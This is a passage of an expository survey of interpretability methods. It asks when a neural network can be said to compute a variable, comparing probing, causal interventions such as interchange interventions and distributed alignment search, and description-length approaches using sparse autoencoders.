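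The proof is sound, but I don't think it defeats the decodability view, because supporters care about what a later layer could easily use. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a legitimate target but say that nobody had yet defined it rigorously. Ease of extraction also affected their own estimates of how much more BERT's vectors reveal about part of speech than simple word vectors do. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the estimate was slightly negative, which should be impossible with perfect probes. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data.

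### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that depends on who is reading. One first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting *Y* from *X*, and H_V(*Y*) is the lowest without seeing *X*. Usable information is the difference:

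I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. In the equality task, suppose each item is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For linear probes, the raw items A1 and A2 contain 0 bits of usable information about whether they match, because no linear probe has a lower average loss than always predicting a 50% chance of a match. The hand-built network's two neurons contain 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so it does not reflect the layer's computation.

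*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a problem with baselines. Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline probe, such as one given only the word, from the score of a probe on the hidden state. A layer that encoded part of speech only for the rare words whose tag depends on context would score below the baseline, even though it holds exactly the information the baseline lacks. Conditional probing instead compares a probe given both the baseline and the hidden state with one given the baseline alone. In ELMo, the first contextual layer had 0.04 bits more usable part-of-speech information than the second under simple subtraction, but about 0.02 bits more when the probe was also given the word.

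Every result under this definition depends on V, and the theory doesn't determine which V is right. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. The same trade-off arises for alignment maps. Usable information also doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs. In both the table network and the hand-built network, the neurons contain 1 bit of linearly usable information about "first pair same", so codelength distinguishes the two networks better.

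### Properties that the network does not need

All these repairs concern whether the property is really in the activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether its presence shows that the network needs it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

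A probe could read tense almost equally well from both. For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when tense had varied, where guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, but whether tense had varied in training still made little difference.

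In a synthetic version, a network compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could detect *c* well above chance, although its presence was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded *c* less well but did the main task equally well, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

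Accurately decoding a property from the activations doesn't establish that the model uses it. It may still be some evidence of use when the property is easy to extract. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties with shorter codelengths. But a correlation across properties can't settle any single case, and testing use directly means changing or removing the property in the activations.

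### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses probes and controls. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the check on a high probe score, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random word tags much as Hewitt and Liang did. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adopts usable information, including a version that scores one example at a time. That score can be negative when a predictor would have done better by ignoring the input.

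*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to a new shortcut. Its probes use hidden states from a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering, to predict whether patching a state into another run will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can beat this control only by distinguishing successes from failures at that position.

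The score in that study is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the states differ in more than their place in the chain.

### What a successful probe licenses

With suitable controls, a successful probe supports the claim that a probe of that kind can extract the property from that layer, on inputs like those tested. Belinkov concludes that probing supports absolute claims less well than comparisons, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, or from a trained network than from an untrained one. Knowing what can be extracted is enough for some purposes. Ravichander and colleagues point out that if people plan to feed the hidden states into another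 system, what matters is what those states contain, not how it got there.

Failure is informative only about the probes that researchers tried. Hewitt and Liang's probes for grammatical links between words reached 89.0% with a simple bilinear form and 92.3% with a hidden layer, and they concluded that some of ELMo's information about sentence structure was out of the simpler probe's reach. (The more flexible probe also scored 93.0% on random links, so that conclusion needs some caution.)

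Probing also cannot distinguish the three-gate circuit from the network with separate detectors for "both pairs match" and "neither pair matches", which could not be told apart by behaviour either. Both networks compare the first pair somewhere, so a linear probe can read "first pair same" from either one with the same accuracy and a similar codelength. The networks differ in what happens to the answer when someone overwrites such a comparison.

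## The view that a variable must control the output under intervention

The causal view requires that overwriting a variable's activations change the output as the hypothesised algorithm implies. This experiment can expose an idle unit that reading activations would miss. The idle unit in the circuit described earlier, for example, passes every probing test for "first pair same" but has no effect on the answer.

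Networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that networks avoid this problem, because a researcher can rerun the same input and change only one thing.

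### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called a mediator. Vig and colleagues treat neurons and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) as mediators between a prompt and the model's next word.

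Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she", which gave 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. After they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio was 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. Let *y*(*x*, *z*) be this ratio when the prompt contains the word *x* and the mediator has the value *z*, and let *z*(*x*) be the value that the mediator takes by itself when the prompt contains *x*. The three effects are

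total = *y*(man, *z*(man)) / *y*(nurse, *z*(nurse)) − 1,

direct = *y*(man, *z*(nurse)) / *y*(nurse, *z*(nurse)) − 1,

indirect = *y*(nurse, *z*(man)) / *y*(nurse, *z*(nurse)) − 1.

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Researchers measure the indirect effect of one head by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and giving only that head the value it would have had for "man". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) defines the natural indirect effect as the average of this indirect effect over a set of prompts.

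The same calculation distinguishes the three-gate circuit from the circuit with the idle unit. When the input changes from 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 1, 1, both circuits switch from yes to no. In the three-gate circuit, the whole effect goes through B1, "first pair same", so the answer stays yes if we hold B1 fixed. In the other circuit, none of the effect goes through the idle unit.

Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network carried much of the bias effect, and that the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. They call the second result surprising because these effects need not add up in a nonlinear system. In the three-gate circuit, for example, changing 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1 makes both pairs unequal, so the answer remains yes and the total effect is zero. But either the direct or the indirect effect alone would change the answer to no.

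A large indirect effect shows that a component matters, but not what information it carries. A head that shifts GPT-2 from "she" to "he" might carry grammatical gender, or the identity of the word "man", from which later layers work out the pronoun. Geiger, Lu and colleagues similarly object that attribution methods, which give each component a single score for its contribution to the output, cannot distinguish components with different roles.

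### Erasing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) starts from a property that a probe can read, erases it from the hidden state, and measures how the model's predictions change. One way to erase a property is to train a linear probe for it, remove the directions the probe relies on, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the model was using the property, its predictions should get worse. In its experiments on BERT with properties such as part of speech, a high probing score did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

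Erasure therefore directly tests whether a network uses a variable, but it shows little about how. Take the two neurons that compare A1 with A2 in the hand-built equality network. Setting both to zero on every run cuts the number of correct answers from 16 to 8, so the network was using them. But setting A1 and A2 to zero instead also leaves 8 correct answers, so the size of the drop doesn't distinguish erasing "first pair same" from erasing the two items the network computes it from. Setting the two neurons to zero also isn't neutral, because zero on both is this network's code for "same".

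### Swapping values between runs

Replacing one meaningful value with another gives a sharper test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses "activation patching" for any overwriting of activations during a run, whether with zeros, noise or values from a different input. An interchange intervention uses values from a different input. The network processes a base input, and a source input supplies the replacement values. Defenders of the method argue that each component then takes only values that it has on some input.

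Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third. With 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 6 as the source input, the experimenter copies the activations at that location from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location carried only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it carried the complete sum, the output would be 15, and if it had no effect, the output would stay at 6. One swap therefore distinguishes four accounts of what the location carries, whereas a mediation score would show only that the output changed.

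Their method is to state the algorithm, search for activations that might carry its variables, and test each candidate with swaps like this one. They applied it to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another, on a dataset full of nested quantifiers and negations. A model based on BERT scored 88% and partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that generated the labels. An older recurrent network scored 46% and showed no such structure.

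### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction generalises the addition test. An alignment gives each variable *X* in the algorithm its own set of activations, along with a map from the values of those activations to the values of *X*. It can leave some activations unassigned. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(ᵢ))

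for every intervention *i* that overwrites one or more of these sets with values the maps can translate. *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates the intervention. In words, one can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and perform it on the algorithm, and the outcome is the same.

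Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set *P* of pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

IIA = (1/|*P*|) Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

where the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If IIA is 100% over every possible pair, the algorithm with that one intermediate variable is an abstraction of the network. For large networks, researchers have to settle for a sample of pairs.

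A network can behave perfectly without having perfect IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that should answer yes only if both its inputs are 1. One hidden neuron equals 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, the other equals 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, and the network answers yes if they add up to more than 1. It is right on all four inputs. To test whether the first neuron stands for the first input, we can run the network on 0, 1 (the base) and swap in the value that neuron has on 1, 0 (the source). If it does, the answer should become yes. But the neurons now hold 0.45 and 0.5, so the answer is still no. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

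The failed swap also qualifies the defence of interchange interventions. Each neuron's value occurs on some real input, but no input produces 0.45 and 0.5 together.

### A swap worked through by hand

The hand-built equality network of Geiger, Harding and Icard passes the test and is small enough to check. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute A1 − A2, A2 − A1, A3 − A4 and A4 − A3, with negative results replaced by zero. Let *d*₁ be the sum of the first two and *d*₂ the sum of the last two. Each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The second layer computes *d*₁ − *d*₂, *d*₂ − *d*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂, again with negatives replaced by zero. The output neuron multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them and replaces a negative total with zero. The answer is yes if the result is zero and no if it is positive.

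The alignment assigns B1 to the first two neurons of the first layer. In this example, the base is 1, 1, 0, 1, whose first pair matches and second pair doesn't. The source is 1, 0, 0, 0, whose first pair doesn't match.

| | Base run | Source run | Base run after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
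| Weighted total | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | no | yes |

In the three-gate circuit, the swap changes B1 from "same" to "different". B2 is already "different", so B1 and B2 now agree and the circuit outputs yes, as the network does. The network outputs no for both the base and the source, so the yes can't come from copying the source's output.

A source that begins 0, 1 would put 0, 1 in the two neurons instead of 1, 0. The output would be the same, because the second layer uses only their sum. For the same reason, the swap works for every other pair of inputs, so the IIA for B1 is 100%.

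A neuron can encode a variable and affect the output without playing that variable's causal role. The third neuron of the second layer equals *d*₁, so a probe could read "first pair same" from it without error, and it feeds into the output. But swapping only this neuron gives an IIA of 62.5%. A neuron with no effect would get 50%, because half of all sources have the same value of B1 as the base and so require no change. The third neuron does affect the answer, but changing it doesn't do what changing B1 would do, because the comparison of *d*₁ with *d*₂ has already happened in the neurons beside it.

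Swaps also distinguish the circuit from rivals that behaviour and probes could not rule out. Suppose the table network, which has one neuron per row, computes its output by adding up the neurons for the "yes" rows. Replacing a source whose first pair matches with one whose first pair differs then shifts the output by the same amount for every base input. Under the circuit, this change should push the output towards "no" when the base's second pair matches and towards "yes" when it doesn't. So no set of neurons, direction or linear subspace in the table's layer can match the circuit on 100% of swaps.

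The network with separate detectors for "both pairs match" and "neither pair matches" is a harder case, because it compares the first pair twice. Overwriting one comparison gives an IIA of 75%, but overwriting both gives 100%. Under constructive abstraction, a variable can occupy any set of activations, so this network counts as having a B1 stored in two places, though that may seem generous because it never uses a single shared comparison. Changing both copies together has the effect of changing B1, and someone who wanted to control the network would need to know that there are two.

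### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations to swap. Early studies tried many groups of neurons, which could miss a variable entirely. For example, the network whose two hidden neurons hold its inputs rotated by 20 degrees outputs yes if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first neuron raises the total from 0.60 to 1.54, so the answer is still no. The algorithm requires a yes, because the swap should change the first input to 1. If we instead rotate the hidden states back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and reapply the rotation, the total is 1.88 and the answer is yes.

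Geiger, Wu and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2023, distributed alignment search or DAS, which learns the rotation. Researchers first write down the algorithm, choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable may occupy. They freeze the network and start from a random rotation *R*. For each training example they run the network on a base and on one source per variable, and rotate the hidden states. They then replace the coordinates reserved for each variable with those of its source, keep the base's values for all other coordinates, and rotate back. With two variables, the new hidden state is

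*h*_new = *R*⁻¹(*P*₀*Rh*_base + *P*₁*Rh*_source 1 + *P*₂*Rh*_source 2),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ select the coordinates of the two variables and *P*₀ selects the rest. The network finishes its run from *h*_new. Meanwhile, the researchers perform the matching swap on the algorithm to find the correct output. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two, which is large when the network gives the algorithm's answer a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to reduce this loss and leaves the network's weights alone.

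Their first test case was the trained three-layer equality network described earlier. The table gives the highest IIA, in per cent, across the sizes they tried. Guessing would give about 50.

| Variables sought | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | Learned rotation | 100 | 67 | 53 |
| Both equality relations | Search over groups of neurons | 60 | 56 | 52 |
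| First pair's equality only | Learned rotation | 99 | 65 | 50 |
| Identity of the first item | Learned rotation | 52 | 55 | 52 |

Even the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached only 73% in the first layer. The network had apparently spread the two relations over the same neurons, as in the 20-degree example. The low scores in later layers don't count against the variables, since by then the network has probably combined them into the answer. (These are scores on the data used to train the rotation, and the best of three attempts, so they are somewhat flattering.)

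The researchers then tested whether the coordinates for "first pair same" held the items themselves, which later layers could then compare. They trained a second rotation inside that subspace to find the first item's identity. IIA was at most 51%, so they concluded that the network had computed an abstract relation.

A language task gave the opposite result. A version of BERT had to predict whether sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" imply the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for whether the first word entails the second. But a second rotation split this subspace into representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%, so the apparent entailment variable consisted of the two words' identities. A subspace can therefore have perfect IIA for an abstract variable while encoding something less abstract, and testing whether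 it splits in this way should be standard.

A search over rotations might find structure that training did not put there, so the researchers also tested DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise the IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The researchers took this as evidence that DAS doesn't create new behaviour out of random structure. It also means that an IIA from a very wide layer needs to be compared with one from a random network. This problem is far worse with non-linear maps than with rotations.

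### Training a network to have the variable

Researchers can also use the same loss to build a variable into a network. In interchange intervention training, they fix the alignment in advance and update the network's weights by gradient descent. For the network that answers yes only to 1, 1, a single update raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100% without changing its behaviour on the four inputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on images containing four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the correct answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. The training images left out certain digits in each position, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, so the test required the network to handle new combinations of position and digit. The researchers aligned each digit's value with one quadrant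 of an early layer.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Test IIA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| With linear probes for the four digits | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| With extra images made by moving digits around | 90.90 | 92.00 |
| With interchange interventions | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| With interchange interventions, same position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |

The second row is a problem for the decodability view, because the network failed every test image even though training had rewarded it for making the digits readable from those quadrants. The last row shows a limit of the causal view, since swaps generalised only when they could move a digit's representation from one position to another. Without such moves, IIA was 99.47% on the training images and 16.88% on the test images. A score close to 100% on familiar inputs therefore supports a claim about those inputs only.

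In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the dataset of nested quantifiers and negations. With extra training examples, the model behaved perfectly, but its IIA for the intended variable stayed very low. Interchange intervention training brought both behavioural accuracy and IIA close to 100%. The first model may have used a different algorithm, or stored the same variable somewhere other than the location the researchers had chosen.

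### Locating variables in language models

For years, each new method for finding variables came with its own tests. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods on the same models, tasks and pairs of inputs. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding a circuit, meaning the components and connections that produce a behaviour. The other scores methods for locating a particular variable.

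One task is answering multiple-choice questions. The hypothesised algorithm computes the position of the correct choice, then looks up the letter at that position. To separate the two variables, the benchmark uses sources in which both the position and the letters differ from the base. Suppose the base has choices A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source has choices P to S and the second is correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce B, the base's second letter, and replacing its answer letter with the source's should produce Q.

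All the methods start by expressing the hidden state as a list of features. DAS learns its features from the algorithm. The others begin with ready-made features and learn which ones to swap to maximise IIA. These features are individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The simplest baseline swaps the entire hidden state.

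These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the average IIA across layers, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
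| A city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| A city's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| The carried 1 in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best, and Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to guide how it constructs features. They treat its score as a ceiling for the others. Comparing SAE features with plain neurons is more informative. SAEs were meant to improve on neurons and are popular because their features often look meaningful to people, but those features were no better than neurons for locating these known variables. SAE features may still be useful for discovering variables nobody has thought of, which the benchmark doesn't test.

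The city tasks show why a test has to check what an intervention leaves unchanged. Swapping the variable for Paris's country should change the answer to a question about its country but not one about its continent. Swapping the whole hidden state changes everything at once, so it does badly. Elsewhere, the same baseline reached 100% for the answer letter in some layers, presumably because by then the hidden state held little else that affected the output.

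Addition is the clearest failure. In 17 + 25, the units add up to more than 9, so the schoolbook method carries a 1 to the tens. If the model does this, replacing its carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The benchmark's baselines performed at chance on Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success on Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a way that linear features miss. Llama got 96% of the additions right, so it may be adding by a method other than the schoolbook one.

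Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. One team entered the variable track with two non-linear extensions of DAS, and both improved on DAS for the city tasks. On Llama, the simpler extension raised the IIA for a city's country from 58% to 70% on average and from 64% to 79% at the best layer. For the carried 1, it scored 53% on average and 65% at best, against 54% and 65% for DAS. The team didn't submit a result for the more flexible extension on that task. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough non-linear map might find features that aren't in the model, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself. They call for more controls before treating the higher scores as better evidence.

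## The view that a variable must shorten the description of the network

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when a pattern is really in the data rather than only a way of looking at them. He answered that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data that uses the pattern and takes fewer bits than the bit map, which lists every data point. The pattern is real even if no one has found that description.

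Dennett's example is a set of pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Each picture starts as the same sequence of black and white blocks, and random noise then flips some of the dots. A bit map of any picture takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the blocks in a few words and list the exceptions. If noise flips a fraction *p* of the dots, an efficient list takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

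H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. The list takes about 73 bits at 1% noise, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% it takes 900 bits by itself, and there is no pattern left to exploit.

Tolerating some errors can also keep the list short. Dennett imagines two people who see different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other more complicated with fewer. He holds that both patterns can be real, and that there may be no further fact about which is right. This view is more permissive than most interpretability research, which looks for the variables a particular network computes.

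### Where the circuit overtakes the table

For binary items, the 16-row table took 16 bits and the three-gate circuit about 22, so by a strict count B1, "first pair same", isn't worth positing. The result changes if each item can take more than two values. With *k* values, the table needs *k*⁴ bits, one for each input. Suppose the circuit's description includes a *k* × *k* grid for each pair, showing which values match, so that it doesn't rely on a ready-made concept of sameness. With 4 bits for the last gate and 10 for the wiring, as before, the circuit takes 2*k*² + 14 bits.

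| Values per item | Table (bits) | Circuit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 22 |
| 3 | 81 | 32 |
| 4 | 256 | 46 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 214 |

With three or more item values, the circuit is a shorter description than the table because B1 reduces the *k*² possible first pairs to a single bit, and the rest of the description doesn't have to mention those items again. The saving has the same source as in the thirst example, and it remains even when the system makes many errors. If a system with ten item values broke the rule on a random 5% of inputs, listing the exceptions would take about 2,860 bits, but the circuit and its exceptions together would still be less than a third as long as the table.

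These are descriptions of the answers, however. A network with a separate neuron for each of the 10,000 inputs gives the same answers, so the circuit is just as short a description of its behaviour, although no part of that network plays the role of B1. To credit the variable to the network, the short description has to cover something inside it. Researchers have tried this with activations, with weights and with whole explanations. (Description-length probing also counts bits, but only the bits needed to send one property that the researcher has already chosen.)

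### Sparse descriptions of activations

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state *x* into a list of feature activations, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate hidden state:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc), *x̂* = *W*_dec *f*(*x*) + *b*_dec.

The function σ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative, and each column of *W*_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

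‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*(*x*)),

where the first term measures reconstruction error and *S* penalises using many features. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a worse reconstruction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 whose hidden states have 768 entries. The largest SAE had 98,304 features, of which about 44 were active at a time.

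Researchers want an SAE to find features that people can understand, but human ratings are slow to collect and provide no gradient for training, so sparsity is a convenient substitute. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue in *Interpretability as Compression* that description length is a better target than sparsity, which is only one part of it.

### Counting bits instead of active features

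Suppose someone wants to send a network's hidden states to a friend who will accept a small error. She sends the decoder once, and then sends the active features for each hidden state. With a dictionary of *D* features, it takes log₂ *D* bits to say which feature is active and *B* bits to say how strongly. If *L*₀ features are active, the message for one hidden state takes at most about

*L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*) bits.

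For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, the message takes about 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending all 768 neurons at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also imagine a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. They report 13,993 bits for it, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds, and adding them gives about 2,006. The SAE's message is still the shortest, though by a smaller margin, and it misses 7% of the variance in the hidden states, while the other two methods miss none.

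Without the L(model) term, which counts the decoder's own bits, the extreme dictionary would make pure memorisation look like the best explanation. In practice, the dictionary needs entries only for the hidden states in the dataset. With 300 million tokens, naming an entry takes 28 bits, compared with 1,405 bits per token for the ordinary SAE. But each entry is itself a full hidden state of 5,376 bits, which brings the total to about 5,404 bits per token. The ordinary SAE's decoder adds less than half a bit per token over the same dataset.

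A general-purpose compression program might produce a shorter message than any SAE, but nobody could read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition they call independent additivity, under which the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains more than 300 million pairs, so people could not learn what the features mean if each pair needed its own explanation.

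The sparsest set of features does not always have the shortest description. Suppose features A and B each appear in 10% of inputs. An SAE can learn A and B, or three features that never overlap: A alone, B alone, and both together. The two sets reconstruct the hidden states equally well. The bit counts below are for sending whether each feature is on, using the best code for its frequency.

| A and B occur together in | Average active features, two learned | Average active features, three learned | Bits, two learned | Bits, three learned |
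|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three-feature version is always sparser. In the first row, A and B are independent, so the extra feature captures only coincidence. It lengthens the description and is correctly rejected. In the second row, A and B usually occur together, so a feature for the combination shortens the description. This is a small model of feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries replace a general feature with many specialised ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

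Sparsity and short description also favor different codes when features form a hierarchy. If half of all inputs mention animals and half of those mention birds, an SAE can have one feature for birds and another for all other animals, and sending both takes an average of 1.62 bits per input. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is on, takes an average of 1.5 bits. The second code uses more active features, so training an SAE for sparsity does not favor it.

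Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error but different dictionary sizes and sparsity. The least sparse learned small fragments of digits, and the sparsest learned features that looked like whole digits memorised from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description fell in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging because the researchers did not specify strokes in advance. But the SAEs encoded images rather than the activations of a trained network, so the experiment supports using description length to find sensible parts and provides little evidence about which parts a network uses.

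### Dictionaries that do not settle

Leask and colleagues found evidence that the lists of features SAEs learn are incomplete and include features that break down into smaller ones. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that don't break down this way. If SAEs discovered the variables a network really uses, one might expect larger dictionaries to converge on a canonical list.

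To test completeness, they added single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

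To see whether features break down further, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. For example, it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these features are only partly built from simpler ones.

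Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty, and illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE learns six features, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one.

Switching from sparsity to description length does not automatically solve this. If all nine combinations are equally common, sending each feature's on-or-off state separately takes about 5.5 bits with six features and 4.5 bits with nine, so the combined features still give the shorter description. If the code instead uses one three-valued variable for colour and another for shape, sending both values takes 3.17 bits, exactly as many as naming one of nine combinations, and the six-feature dictionary takes fewer bits to send. So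 the shortest description contains "colour" only if the description language allows variables with more than two values.

The results of Leask and colleagues undermine the inference from "this feature appears in a good sparse description" to "this is the unit with which the network computes", though they note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. This fits the benchmark results of Mueller and colleagues, where SAE features had no advantage over plain neurons. Someone who follows Dennett can still accept that dictionaries of different sizes exploit different real patterns, and Leask and colleagues themselves recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

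### Sparse features in untrained networks

A second criticism is based on untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then used a language model to score how interpretable the features were. The language model saw text that activated a feature, described the feature, and then judged from the description alone whether the right words were marked in new examples.

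In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. So a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. The method can produce low scores, though, since a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored close to chance.

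The likely reason is that a random network still keeps different words apart. Any given word is rare, so a list of the words present is already a sparse description, and Heap and colleagues show with toy models that random layers can preserve or even sharpen this kind of structure. The features support this explanation. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

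Heap and colleagues object to the scoring, but accept that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that an SAE may correctly describe a random network's simple computation. The view that variables are justified by shortening descriptions faces a further problem, because a short description of the activations may mostly describe the text. One fix would be to assume that the receiver already has the text, and count only the savings beyond what a list of its tokens provides. Conditional probing corrects for a baseline in the same way.

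### Decomposing the weights

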